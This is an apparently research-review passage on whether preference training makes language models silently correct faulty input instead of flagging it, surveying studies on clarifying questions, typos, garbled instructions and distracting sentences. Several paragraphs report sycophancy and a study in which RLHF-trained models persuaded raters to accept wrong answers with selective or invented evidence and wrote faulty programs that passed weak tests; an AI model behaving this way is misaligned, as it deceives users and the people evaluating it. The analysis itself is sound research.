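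They did test a related idea. Starting from three base models, they trained versions to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous factual questions. They then ranked candidate clarifying questions in two ways and trained the models on each ranking. One ranking came from an existing reward model, built on 3.8 million ratings of single replies. For the other, a simulated user answered the clarifying question, and the question ranked higher if the model's next answer was what that user wanted. The scores below combine precision and recall over the answers that different users expected:

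| Base model | Before preference training | Ranked by the single-reply reward model | Ranked by the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Ratings of single replies were a poor guide to which questions would be useful. But this experiment compared questions only with other questions, so it does not show whether a direct answer would have been better.

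*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) bears more directly on the effect of preference training itself. They studied "grounding acts", the clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements (such as "I see") that people use to check that they understand each other. They took real conversations in teaching, emotional support and persuasion, and had a model write the expert's next message at each point. GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a grounding act.

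To look for the cause, Shaikh and colleagues trained the base model Mistral 7B in two stages and tested it at ten points in each. The first stage, instruction tuning, had no clear effect on how well the model's grounding acts agreed with the human expert's. The second was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Agreement fell for all three kinds of act as this stage went on, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89.

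Agreement measures whether the model asks in the same places as a person, not how often it asks. In the emotional support conversations, the model asked clarifying questions in 0.47% of its messages before DPO and 0.93% after it. These figures are too small and uncertain to show a rise or a fall. Follow-up questions fell from about 20% to 16%, while acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19%. The researchers also tested Llama models trained on ratings from real people, which used fewer grounding acts after preference training. The study supports the idea that preference training can reduce checking, but it did not test whether this training makes models flag fewer errors, because none of the conversations contained planted errors.

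A more direct clue comes from UltraFeedback, the preference data used in the Mistral experiment. Shaikh and colleagues found that 13.77% of its preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.35% of its rejected ones.

These figures give a rough estimate of the preference for answers without questions. If questions appeared independently in the two answers of each pair, about 27% of pairs would have a question in only one answer, and the answer without it would have won about 58% of those pairs. If some requests tend to produce questions in both answers, fewer pairs would differ in this way, and the preference would have to be stronger to produce the same totals. In the earlier model, with β = 0.1, a 58% preference would reduce the share of replies containing questions from 50% to about 3%.

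This calculation shows that a percentage near 65% is plausible, but it cannot establish the real figure for flags. An AI model, not people, produced the UltraFeedback ratings. The search also counted closing pleasantries such as "Would you like to know more?", and the answers with questions may have been worse in other ways.

### Agreement and persuasion

Research on RLHF has also examined sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested. They also found that raters in existing preference data were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. People and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

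This gives some support to the hypothesis, because flagging an error means telling users they have made a mistake, and raters, standing in for users, may not enjoy reading that. But sycophancy and silent repair are alike only in failing to mention the problem. A sycophantic model accepts what the user wrote, so it would answer literally from clause 2, "within 13 days", while silent repair replaces the contract's 13 with 30.

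Later work has made the origin of sycophancy less clear. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models, from base models to the released assistants. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model already deferred to such claims, and gave a professor's claim more weight than one from an unreliable source. In a second test, the researchers objected after the model answered: "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers, while every version with further training changed its answers more often than its base model did.

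Yao and colleagues suggest that earlier studies disagreed partly because they counted only how often an answer changed. A model changes its answer when the user's claim reduces that answer's lead by more than the lead itself. Suppose a claim reduces the lead by 2 points in both a base model and the model tuned from it. If the base model's answer led by 1.5 points and the tuned model's by 3, only the base model will change its answer, although the claim affected both equally. Studies of silent repair could make a similar mistake if they counted how often a model failed to flag a fault without checking whether it had recognised the fault.

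A faulty contract is closer to the first test than to the second, because the error is already in the prompt and nobody is arguing with the model. So even for sycophancy, the behaviour that most resembles reading a faulty document was present before any ratings. It is also unclear how much users mind sycophantic replies. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research on sycophancy and found that it had not evaluated how people perceive them.

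Raters can also reward wrong answers for being convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues asked people to judge answers a model gave before and after preference training in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide whether the model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to check a program.

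People approved the model's answers more often after training, but the answers were barely more correct. With a reward model built on general chat ratings, approval on the reading task rose by 9.4 percentage points. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers before and 70.2% after. The trained model supported its wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. In the programming task, it produced faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tended to write.

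These results show what can happen when raters lack the time to find a fault. If neither reply mentions the clash in clause 2 and the rater also misses it, the ratings cannot favour noticing it, and a confident "within 30 days" would look like a good answer. Wen and colleagues used models with about seven billion parameters, small by current standards, and their tasks contained no deliberate faults in the user's text.

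### An argument from flawed mathematics problems

Igor Rivin applies the hypothesis to faulty input in *Frontier LLMs Refuse Too Little, or RLHF Considered Harmful*, an essay from May 2026. One of his examples is a problem about the equation dY/dz = AY in which the word "where" is followed immediately by a large matrix, presumably because the writer left out "A =". According to Rivin, leading models assume that the matrix is A and solve the problem without mentioning the assumption.

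Rivin's main evidence comes from nearly 200 research problems that mathematicians had written and reviewed for a commercial benchmark. He ran them through an automated validator, which judged more than half badly posed. About a third of these lacked something essential, and another half had ambiguities that could affect the answer. Rivin reports that the models that originally attempted the problems never asked for clarification. He blames RLHF, arguing that raters score an answer above a clarifying question "almost regardless of context".

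The essay provides no rating data for that claim and does not compare models before and after preference training. It also gives no false-alarm rate for the validator, so a specialist who knew the usual conventions might have accepted some of the flagged problems. Rivin calls the numbers provisional. He also has an interest in the conclusion, since he uses the essay to promote his own tool for checking problems.

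Another of his tests is some evidence against RLHF as the cause. He gave nine models an underspecified geometry problem and asked them to act as validators. Eight listed the defects and asked for clarification. The ninth, running at its highest reasoning setting, chose one interpretation and answered. If these were ordinary chat models, most of them could evidently still flag a fault after preference training when asked to check for one, whereas the models that attempted the benchmark problems had the task of solving them.

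Rivin also found that models refused less often when he required answers in a fixed format with a field for the final answer, even though they could have used that field to refuse. Requiring this kind of format could therefore cause some of the silence about faults that he attributes to ratings. This matters for contract software, which often has a model fill in fields such as "payment period".

### How ratings could reward a flag

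One argument against the hypothesis is that raters see both replies together. A rater who missed the clash in clause 2 would learn about it from the reply that flags it, and the reply that ignored it would then look careless. This protection fails if no candidate reply flags the fault. It also depends on raters checking whether a flag is correct. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that a hurried rater might reward an impressive flag for a fault that does not exist.

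Raters can be told in writing to value flags, and developers have published the behaviour they want. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec "our formal framework for model behavior". Anthropic's constitution for Claude advises pointing out extra bugs, and a rater who followed that advice would prefer a reply that gives 30 days and mentions the 13. Neither document is evidence of what raters chose.

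InstructGPT offers some evidence that further training does not always favour a confident guess. When Ouyang and colleagues told their models to reply "I have no comment" if they were unsure, the preference-trained models tended to do so rather than state something false, and they did this better than the base model, GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues also list "long hedging answers to simple questions" among InstructGPT's faults, which would be surprising if raters had always rewarded the smoothest reply.

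A scoring rule can require a model to point out faults in its input. *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, includes problems that its creators had rejected as inconsistent or missing necessary information. On these problems, a model gets credit only if it explains that the problem has no well-defined answer as written. Giving a specific answer counts as wrong, and so does refusing without discussing the mathematics. If a developer used the same rule as a training reward, a model would get no reward for silently repairing a problem and answering the repaired version.

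Zhang and colleagues showed that preference training can make a model ask more questions. They trained three models that could either answer directly or ask for clarification. Before preference training, the models asked in about 12%, 40% and 43% of cases. They then applied DPO, rating each response by the outcome of the simulated conversation and preferring the direct answer in a tie. Afterwards, the models asked in 56%, 57% and 61% of cases. Shaikh and colleagues had used the same training method, so the two studies probably got opposite results because their ratings measured different things.

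The wording of a flag could matter as much as its presence. Suppose that half of a model's replies to the bookkeeper are smooth, a quarter ask about the clash without giving a date, and a quarter give the date and add one sentence about the clash. Suppose also that raters find the unanswered question annoying and the added sentence useful. With these invented rewards, the formula for the optimum gives the following shares:

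| Reply | Reward | Share at the start | Share when β = 1 | Share when β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth answer | 1.0 | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| Question without an answer | 0.0 | 25% | 9% | almost 0% |
| Answer with a one-sentence flag | 1.5 | 25% | 41% | 99% |

The flagged replies average a reward of 0.75, below the smooth reply's 1.0. Strong training still leads the model to flag the error almost every time, because it favours the individual replies that score highest rather than the category with the highest average. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* makes a similar point about corrections, which need to do well among the highest-scoring answers as well as on average. Raters who dislike most flags could therefore still train a model to flag the error in clause 2, if some of its replies answer the question first and keep the flag short.

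## Typos and garbled wording before and after tuning

Ratings could push a model towards or away from flagging errors, so answering the question requires evidence from models before and after tuning. Most available tests use typos or scrambled words, which researchers can add to thousands of questions automatically. These tests measure how well each version answers damaged questions, not whether it mentions the damage. An older test, which asks models to copy a faulty sentence exactly, comes closer to measuring silent repair.

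### Realistic typos in twelve languages

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, compared base and tuned models on text with realistic typing errors. They made the errors with MulTypo, a program that uses the keyboard layout of each language. It favours long words, because people mistype them more often, so a nine-letter word is one and a half times as likely to get a typo as a four-letter word. It never changes the first letter, and it changes letters near the end of a word more often than letters near the start. For the word "payment", its four kinds of error could look like this:

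| Error | Example | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring key instead of the right one | paymebt | 28.25% |
| Missing letter | paymnt | 28.25% |
| Two letters swapped, each typed with a different hand | paymnet | 28.25% |
| Extra letter from a neighbouring key | paymewnt | 15.25% |

MulTypo does not alter numbers, whether written as digits or words, because a different number could change the right answer. So it would never produce the "13 days" in the supply contract.

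To check whether MulTypo's errors looked realistic, the researchers asked at least 15 people per language to judge sentences containing errors. Half of the sentences had MulTypo's errors, and half had errors generated without regard to keyboard layout. On average, English readers found 10 of the 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with about 5 of the 15 others. MulTypo's errors looked more natural in all of the twelve languages except Arabic.

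The study covered base and tuned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 at three sizes each, for a total of 18 open models with between 1 and 13 billion parameters. The tuned versions are the assistants that the developers released, so a difference between base and tuned versions could come from any stage of the further training.

The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, answer questions about a passage, answer multiple-choice exam questions, solve school mathematics problems from the MGSM test, and translate. Zhao and colleagues added typos to the questions and passages, but not the instructions, at rates of 10%, 40% and 70%. A 10% rate means one typo for every ten words.

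Scores fell as typos increased, much more on some tasks than on others. The tuned Qwen models did almost as well with 10% typos as with none at deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Their scores on questions about a passage fell from just over 50 to about 45. On school mathematics, their scores fell from about 40 with no typos to about 27 with 70% typos. A mathematical solution has several steps, and a misread word can cause errors in all the later ones. Qwen models' scores declined similarly on 60 harder problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

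The effect of typos also depended on the language, so testing only in English would have understated their effect on the Gemma models. With 10% typos, the Gemma models' average score rose slightly in English, from 56.4 to 57.5, but fell in Russian from 57.3 to 50.5. The Qwen models' average in Bengali fell from 38.3 to 31.6.

Realistic typos did less damage than arbitrary ones. At the 40% typo rate, a tuned 4-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 42.7 on school mathematics with MulTypo's errors, 36.2 with errors taken from Wikipedia's edit history, and 26.0 with errors generated without regard to keyboard layout. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models were already exposed to realistic typos in pretraining. That would fit the evidence that base models learn to repair damaged words without training as assistants.

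### Points lost and percentages lost

Whether larger models are more robust depends on whether the drop in score is measured in points or as a percentage of the score on clean text. Zhao and colleagues used percentages and concluded that larger models were generally more robust. The table gives their percentages for the tuned models with 10% typos, averaged over tasks and languages. The points in brackets are calculated from the percentages and the scores.

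| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 9.9% (2.4 points) | 5.7% (2.9 points) | 3.7% (2.3 points) |
| OLMo 2 | 9.5% (1.7 points) | 7.9% (2.5 points) | 4.3% (1.7 points) |
| Qwen3 | 5.7% (1.7 points) | 8.2% (4.0 points) | 5.7% (2.9 points) |

Typos lowered the scores of the smallest and largest Gemma models by almost the same number of points, but the largest looks far more robust when the drop is given as a percentage. The smallest scored only about 24 on clean text, so its 2.4-point drop was a tenth of its score. The largest scored about 61, so a similar drop was a much smaller share. The drop in points is the better measure of how many extra wrong answers users will get, while the percentage drop is closer to the chance that typos spoil an answer the model would otherwise have got right.

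The same difficulty affects the comparison between base and tuned models. The tuned Gemma models fell from about 48 to about 33 on school mathematics at the 40% typo rate, a loss of 15 points or 31%. Suppose the base models had fallen from 30 to 18 (invented numbers), a loss of 12 points or 40%. Tuning would seem to have made the models more fragile if the loss were measured in points, but less fragile if it were measured as a percentage. The tuned models would still score higher on damaged text than the base models did on clean text.

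Zhao and colleagues report that the tuned models often lost at least as many points as the base models, and conclude that instruction tuning improves scores but not robustness. That is a fair summary of the point losses, but it does not show that tuned models are worse at reading typos. A model that solves more problems has more correct answers to lose, and some of the additional problems may be so difficult that any disturbance causes a mistake. A fairer comparison would use only the problems that both versions solve on clean text and count how many each version gets wrong after typos are added.

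Percentages can also mislead when a model can score by guessing. Guessing on four-option questions scores 25% on average, so a model that falls from 35% to 30% has lost a seventh of its score but half of its advantage over guessing.

A model's accuracy score can fall because of the format of its answers. In *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models*, a stray space after the word "Answer:" cut a small tuned Gemma model's score on common-sense questions from 43% to zero. When the researchers told the model which answers were possible and restricted its output to them, the score returned to over 40%. The model could evidently still choose the right option, but had stopped giving it in a form that the marking program accepted.

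These numbers all measure answer robustness. Zhao and colleagues did not count how often a model mentioned a typo, and their set-up would have discouraged models from doing so. The models had only 5 tokens for an exam answer and 200 for a mathematical solution, so one that first wrote "I assume that 'paymebt' means 'payment'" might run out before reaching the answer. By default, each prompt also began with three worked examples that contained typos followed by ordinary correct answers, and a model that imitated them would answer without mentioning the typos. The results therefore cannot show whether tuning affects how likely a model is to mention typos.

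### Training on garbled instructions

*Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* shows the effect of instruction tuning alone more clearly, because its researchers started from base models and used no preference ratings. They trained two sizes each of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 on 122,806 example requests with answers. In different versions of the training data, they garbled the instructions in none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the examples, but left the answers intact.

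The instructions were garbled in six ways: by deleting small grammatical words such as "the" and "of"; by shuffling, deleting, replacing or misspelling about a quarter of the words; or by inserting extra words. The table shows scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, when the models could write out their reasoning. Each cell gives the score for intact test instructions, then the score for garbled ones.

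| Base model | No tuning | Tuned on intact instructions | Tuned on garbled instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66.7 → 54.9 | 66.8 → 50.6 | 66.6 → 53.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.5 → 55.0 | 63.0 → 56.5 | 66.2 → 56.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 82.7 → 68.1 | 83.8 → 70.8 | 83.6 → 70.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.3 → 68.1 | 81.8 → 70.1 | 81.7 → 70.8 |

Ordinary instruction tuning had no consistent effect on robustness. Garbling lowered the small Qwen model's score by 11.8 points before tuning and 16.2 points after it. The model's score on intact instructions hardly changed, so the loss also grew in percentage terms. The small Llama model's loss shrank from 9.5 points to 6.5. The large Qwen model became slightly more robust, and the large Llama model became slightly less so.

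Training on garbled instructions usually improved scores on garbled tests slightly. Compared with training on intact instructions, it raised the small Qwen model's score by 3.2 points and the other three models' scores by less than one point. The small Qwen model still scored below its untuned version. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the largest gain was 1.4 points. On garbled school mathematics problems, the small Llama model did slightly worse after training on garbled instructions than after training on intact ones, and its untuned version did better than both tuned versions.

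The mathematics scores for partly garbled tests look unreliable because they rise as more of the instructions are garbled. After ordinary tuning, the small Qwen model scored 80.6 when all the test instructions were intact, 12.6 when a quarter were garbled and 44.6 when all were garbled. The rise is roughly in proportion to the share of garbled problems, as it would be if the marking program had counted every intact problem in the partly garbled tests as wrong.

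In a separate experiment, the researchers shuffled all the words in every training instruction. On tests with intact wording, the resulting Llama model scored 62.3 on BIG-Bench Hard and 58.0 on school mathematics, compared with 60.9 and 56.0 for a model trained on the same data with readable instructions. The differences are small enough to be chance, but it is surprising that the shuffling did no visible harm. The researchers suggest that the model could infer the task from the rest of each example. For instance, if a long paragraph is followed by a shorter version of it, the model can tell that the task is to shorten the text with little help from the instruction.

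This training might also teach a model never to mention damage in its input. A garbled instruction followed by an ordinary answer is an example of silent repair, and the fully garbled data set contains more than 100,000 of them. The researchers did not test for this effect. To avoid it, a developer could write answers that mention the damage wherever it makes the request ambiguous.

Some of the garbled instructions in the tests did need such a comment. In one, the question "Which sentence has the correct adjective order" became "Which sentence has the following adjective order", although no order followed. The large Llama model, trained on fully garbled instructions, chose the wrong sentence, but it answered a similar question correctly when the instruction contained only misspellings. Like "13 days", the word "following" is correctly spelled and fits its sentence, so a reader notices the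 fault only when looking for something that should be there.

### Human-like judgements of bad sentences

Contreras Kallens and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-3, including one trained on human preferences. They tested the models on judging sentences, subject-verb agreement and knowledge of events, and compared the results with people's answers. Agreement is easy to get wrong in a sentence such as "The key to the cabinets are missing", where the nearest noun is plural but the subject is singular. The preference-trained version was significantly more human-like, and its mistakes were more human-like too.

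This could mean that tuning made the model worse or better at noticing bad sentences. Suppose people reject a certain kind of bad sentence 70% of the time. A model would become more human-like if its rejection rate fell from 90% to 75%, because it missed more faults, or if the rate rose from 40% to 65%, because it noticed more. The one-page published abstract gives no scores for the separate tasks, so we can't tell from it which happened. The model's more human-like mistakes hint that it got worse, since people overlook many faults, but people also reject some grammatical sentences.

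The preference-trained model's uncertainty also closely followed disagreement among people. This could help a model flag a sentence firmly when almost everyone would reject it and more cautiously when readers would disagree. However, the study tested only prompted judgements.

### Copying a faulty sentence exactly

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a 2022 contest for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. In Resisting Correction, one of the winning tasks, a model must repeat a sentence that contains a small error. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the task and its results.

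Each prompt contains the instruction "Repeat the input", two sentences followed by correct copies, and a third sentence with an error, such as "prios" for "priors". The prompt ends with a copy of the third sentence up to that word, and the model passes if it assigns a higher probability to "prios" than to "priors". Guessing would score 50%. The 7,344 items also include altered quotations and singular words changed to plural. People who checked a sample all agreed with the intended answers.

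A model that fails this test corrects text it was explicitly told to copy. In contract work, if a reviewer asked an assistant to quote a clause that mistakenly said "13 days" instead of "30 days", a corrected quotation would hide the error from anyone who didn't check the original.

Small models usually copied the faulty word, while larger ones corrected it more often. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models have stronger expectations about how a sentence should read, and that these are harder to override. In the noisy-channel account, such expectations are a stronger prior. That prior should be irrelevant when the instruction is to copy, because the correct output is whatever the input contains.

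The trend partly reversed in some of the largest models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that Google's PaLM scored 92.6% with 1 billion parameters, 72.8% with 8 billion, 76.7% with 62 billion and 82.7% with 540 billion. McKenzie and colleagues saw signs of a similar recovery in three other families, but the largest model beat the smallest in only one of them, Chinchilla. All these families were base models, so the tendency to correct text against instructions can arise without training on preference ratings.

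Further training seemed to worsen the decline with size, which was steeper in a series of Anthropic models with preference training and in OpenAI's FeedME series, trained on model-written answers that people rated highly. The task's creators observed something similar in the InstructGPT models, and in *inverse scaling prize second round winners* they suspect that RLHF can make the problem worse. This evidence supports the hypothesis more directly than any of the typo results, because the task measures unwanted repair.

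This result is still weak evidence about silent repair in ordinary use. A steeper decline with size does not mean that every tuned model did worse than its base version, since the small tuned models may have started higher. The Anthropic models had also been trained on input formatted as dialogue, but the researchers gave them plain text, which they warn may have affected the results. The test also offered only two ways to continue the sentence, so a model could not copy the error and then point it out, as a good assistant often would.

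The models in these tests are now several generations old. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) repeated the task with Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, which can reason at length before they answer. All three did better when they reasoned for longer. The study varied the amount of reasoning, not model size or training stage, so it cannot show how preference ratings affected these models. But it suggests that a model can overcome the tendency to correct text if it has time to work through the instruction.

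### An experiment that could isolate preference training

None of these studies followed one model through its stages of training and counted flags at each, though there are partial precedents. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) used Resisting Correction to follow models through pretraining, and Yao and colleagues tested open models from several stages for sycophancy. A researcher could do the same with faulty documents, using checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from the end of each stage.

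That would be a useful first step, but a change between two checkpoints could have several causes. A preference stage brings new requests, new answers and more training as well as ratings. To isolate the ratings, an experimenter could start from one instruction-tuned checkpoint and train three copies of it with the same method for the same number of steps:

- The first copy learns from raters' real choices between pairs of answers.
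- The second sees the same pairs, but a coin flip decides which answer counts as the preferred one.
- The third learns from real choices, but the experimenter replaces every pair in which only one answer flags a fault with a pair in which both or neither do.

The outcome to compare is the share of repaired replies that include a correct flag. These invented results show how to interpret the possible patterns:

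| Before the ratings | Real choices | Coin flips | No direct choices about flags | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 30% | 29% | Raters chose against flags |
| 30% | 15% | 30% | 16% | Raters preferred something that goes with silence, such as short or confident answers |
| 30% | 15% | 16% | 15% | The extra training reduced flags whatever the raters chose |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | These ratings had no effect on flags |

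Each test document should have a faulty and a correct version. The faults should include typos, contradictions such as the "13 days" and well-formed text in the wrong place, because a model may treat each kind differently. Half of the requests should be ordinary questions, such as when payment is due, and the other half should ask the model to look for errors. The correct versions test for false alarms. A model that ends every reply with "please check this document for mistakes" should get no credit for doing so. The people who score the replies should not know which copy of the model wrote them.

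A small test could miss a real effect. With 400 repaired replies from each copy, a fall from 30% to 15% would be easy to distinguish from chance. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 25% would require about 1,250 replies from each copy, assuming independent replies and the usual 5% significance threshold. The experimenter should also repeat the training several times, because two runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models.

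The chat format is one confound. Assistants are trained on text with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the reply begins, while a base model may treat those markers as meaningless. The experimenter could test every checkpoint both with the markers and with a plain transcript. Base models often also need a few example replies, and these can decide the result. If none of them flags a fault, the base model probably won't flag one either. One remedy is to use no examples and compare the probabilities the model assigns to two prepared replies, one that flags the fault and one that doesn't, as Resisting Correction does with two spellings. This works for every checkpoint, though a shift in probabilities may be too small to change what users see.

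The example answers used in instruction tuning (the supervised data) can also hide the effect of ratings. If those answers almost never mention faults, the model will flag so few at the start that ratings can hardly lower the rate, and the experiment will seem to show that they do no harm. The experimenter should therefore count the flags in the supervised data and, if necessary, add enough to give the model a moderate starting rate. The result would then show what ratings can do to a model that flags faults, which is slightly different from what they did to an existing assistant.

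Many developers also use reinforcement learning with automatic checks after the preference stage. In a mathematics problem, for example, the model may earn a reward whenever its final number matches the expected one. If the problem contains an error and the expected number is the answer to the corrected version, the model earns the full reward for silently correcting the error and nothing extra for pointing it out. An experimenter who compared only the instruction-tuned checkpoint and the released assistant would wrongly attribute any resulting silence to the raters. The experimenter can avoid this by testing the model immediately after the preference stage and again after the training with automatic checks.

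## Sentences and instructions in the wrong place

A reader can usually spot a typo such as "Paymebt" from the word alone, but needs the surrounding text to spot a misplaced sentence. The parking sentence in clause 5 of the supply contract, for example, would be normal on a sign at the Supplier's gate.

Misplaced text is also harder to repair than a misspelt word, which has few plausible corrections, most of them spelt similarly. A sentence that seems out of place may have come from another clause or document, or it may belong where it is for a reason the reader hasn't worked out. And because a language model processes each word using only the earlier ones, it can't connect the misconduct exception in clause 2 with the liability cap until it reaches clause 5.

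A model can ignore a stray sentence, which is a silent repair, or treat it as intentional and use it. The second reading is also charitable, since people rarely write things for no reason, but it can produce a wrong answer. In both cases, the user doesn't learn that the sentence is out of place.

### One irrelevant sentence in a mathematics problem

Most experiments on stray sentences use school mathematics, because researchers can easily check that the extra sentence doesn't change the correct answer. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) took 100 problems that at least one of its prompting methods could solve and made many versions of each, adding a single irrelevant sentence to every version.

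In one problem, a bar of soap costs $8 and lasts two months, and the task is to work out how much Maria spends on soap in a year. The answer is $48. The added sentence was about a neighbour who buys shampoo and moisturiser every 10 months. In one reply, the model wrote that Maria buys soap every 10 months, and it eventually reached $960. In another, it did not use the 10 months, but it failed to account for a bar lasting two months and answered $96.

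The table shows results for OpenAI's code-davinci-002 on a sample of 4,000 altered problems, about 40 versions of each original. In the last column, one wrong answer among the versions of a problem counts as a failure.

| Prompting method | Correct on original problems | Correct with an added sentence | Problems solved in every version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason step by step | 95.0% | 72.4% | 6% |
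| Split the problem into smaller questions | 94.0% | 77.5% | 18% |
| Write a short program | 83.0% | 54.4% | 5% |

The added sentence lowered accuracy more when it resembled the problem. With step-by-step reasoning, the model solved 63.1% of problems when the sentence was on the same topic and 80.7% when it was on a different one. Sentences about a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem also lowered accuracy more than sentences about strangers. If the same is true of contracts, the misconduct exception is more likely than the parking sentence to mislead a model.

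Shi and colleagues also tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained on preference ratings. With step-by-step reasoning, its score fell from 80.0% to 68.4%, a smaller loss than code-davinci-002's. But when the models split problems into smaller questions, text-davinci-003 solved every version of only 5% of the problems, compared with 18% for code-davinci-002. The models differ in more than preference training, so this comparison can't isolate its effect.

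In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), irrelevant text slightly lowered the score that models gave to the right next word, except in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. This also hints that instruction tuning may help a model disregard stray text. Neither study counted how often a model remarked on such text.

### The five small kiwis

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues, introduced a better-known test called GSM-NoOp, which adds clauses that sound relevant but require no calculation ("no operation"). In one of the problems, reproduced in *DIMSUM* (2025), Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, because the small ones still count. A model that subtracts the five gets 185.

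Subtracting them is an understandable mistake. School problems seldom include a number that the solution doesn't need, so a reader who has seen thousands of them has good reason to expect the five to matter, and the word "but" strengthens that expectation. Someone who reads the misconduct exception in clause 2 as a real exception to the payment deadline is making the same assumption about a contract.

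According to *DIMSUM*, the reasoning model o1-mini failed on the kiwi problem, while much weaker Llama models solved it when also given an outline of how its statements were related. The outline marked the remark about size as background, and with that label the weaker models could evidently do the arithmetic.

Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that such clauses lowered accuracy by up to 65% and concluded that models match familiar patterns rather than reason. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, examined a model's internal workings for a more specific explanation. They rebuilt the test because the original problems were not public, and added a control version of each problem. The control had the same extra number in a neutral description, so a difference between the two versions would come from the wording around the number.

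Their main model was Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. They collected 346 pairs in which the model solved the control version but not the distracting one. Using activation patching, they copied the model's activity on the control problem into its run on the distracting problem, one layer at a time. This fully undid the damage up to layer 22, but by layer 36 it undid only about a tenth.

Qu and Gomes found that the model selects the operations to perform between those layers and fills in the particular numbers only at about layer 40. So in the kiwi problem, the model would have selected subtraction before it processed the five as a number to subtract. The stray clause changes which operations the model selects, and the arithmetic that follows may be correct.

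The researchers then identified 163 attention heads that pushed the model towards using the stray clause and 134 that pushed against it. Doubling the output of the 134 heads corrected 51% of the wrong answers, compared with 19% for a similar number of randomly chosen heads. When they switched off the 163 heads, the model solved only 6% of a set of ordinary problems, all of which it had previously solved. The model therefore also needs these heads to use relevant clauses. As with the typo neurons, there seems to be no separate part of the model that a developer could adjust to handle only faulty text.

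### A remark about cats

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, tested whether models that reason at length before answering disregard irrelevant sentences that can be added to any mathematics problem. They had an AI system search for sentences that made DeepSeek V3 answer incorrectly, then tried three of them on two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and a smaller model trained on R1's answers.

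One sentence was "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives." In an example from the search, it followed a question about coin tosses, and the answer changed from the correct 7/128 to 7/32. Another sentence was advice to save 20% of one's earnings, and the last was a question about whether the answer might be around 175.

The paper's summary says that the cat remark more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. Its own results for 225 problems do not support this:

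| Added sentence | Errors by DeepSeek R1 | Errors by the smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Advice about saving | 1.7 times the baseline | 1.94 times |
| Remark about cats | 1.0 times | 1.24 times |
| Suggested answer of 175 | 2.0 times | 1.24 times |

Having three chances to fail each problem could account for the most prominent result, the tripling of R1's error rate from 1.5% to 4.5%. The 4.5% counts a problem as failed if any of the three added sentences produced a wrong answer. If a model gets 1.5% of its answers wrong and its errors are independent, it will make at least one error in three tries about 4.4% of the time, even with no added sentence (1 − 0.985³ ≈ 0.044). For the smaller model, the same calculation gives 8.2%, and Rajeev and colleagues measured 8.0%.

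The paper does not make clear whether its baseline allows for the three tries. If it doesn't, chance could explain nearly all of the tripling. Some effect may remain, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems, so three tries add fewer errors than the calculation assumes. The separate figures for each sentence avoid this difficulty but rest on very few errors. With 225 problems and a 1.5% error rate, doubling the errors means about three more wrong answers.

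The added sentences also seemed to make replies longer. R1 wrote more than twice as much for 16.2% of the altered problems, and o1 did so for 9.9%. A longer reply costs more but does not necessarily mention the stray sentence.

### Longer distractions

In real work, the stray material is often longer than a sentence. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added whole passages to questions from 11 existing tests. The passages were random documents, unrelated chat histories, or text that an AI model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. These are Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores:

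| Added material | Average over 11 tests | Competition mathematics | Questions that draw on several documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 87.7 | 84.0 |
| Random document | 70.8 | 81.3 | 81.0 |
| Unrelated chat history | 62.5 | 83.3 | 82.8 |
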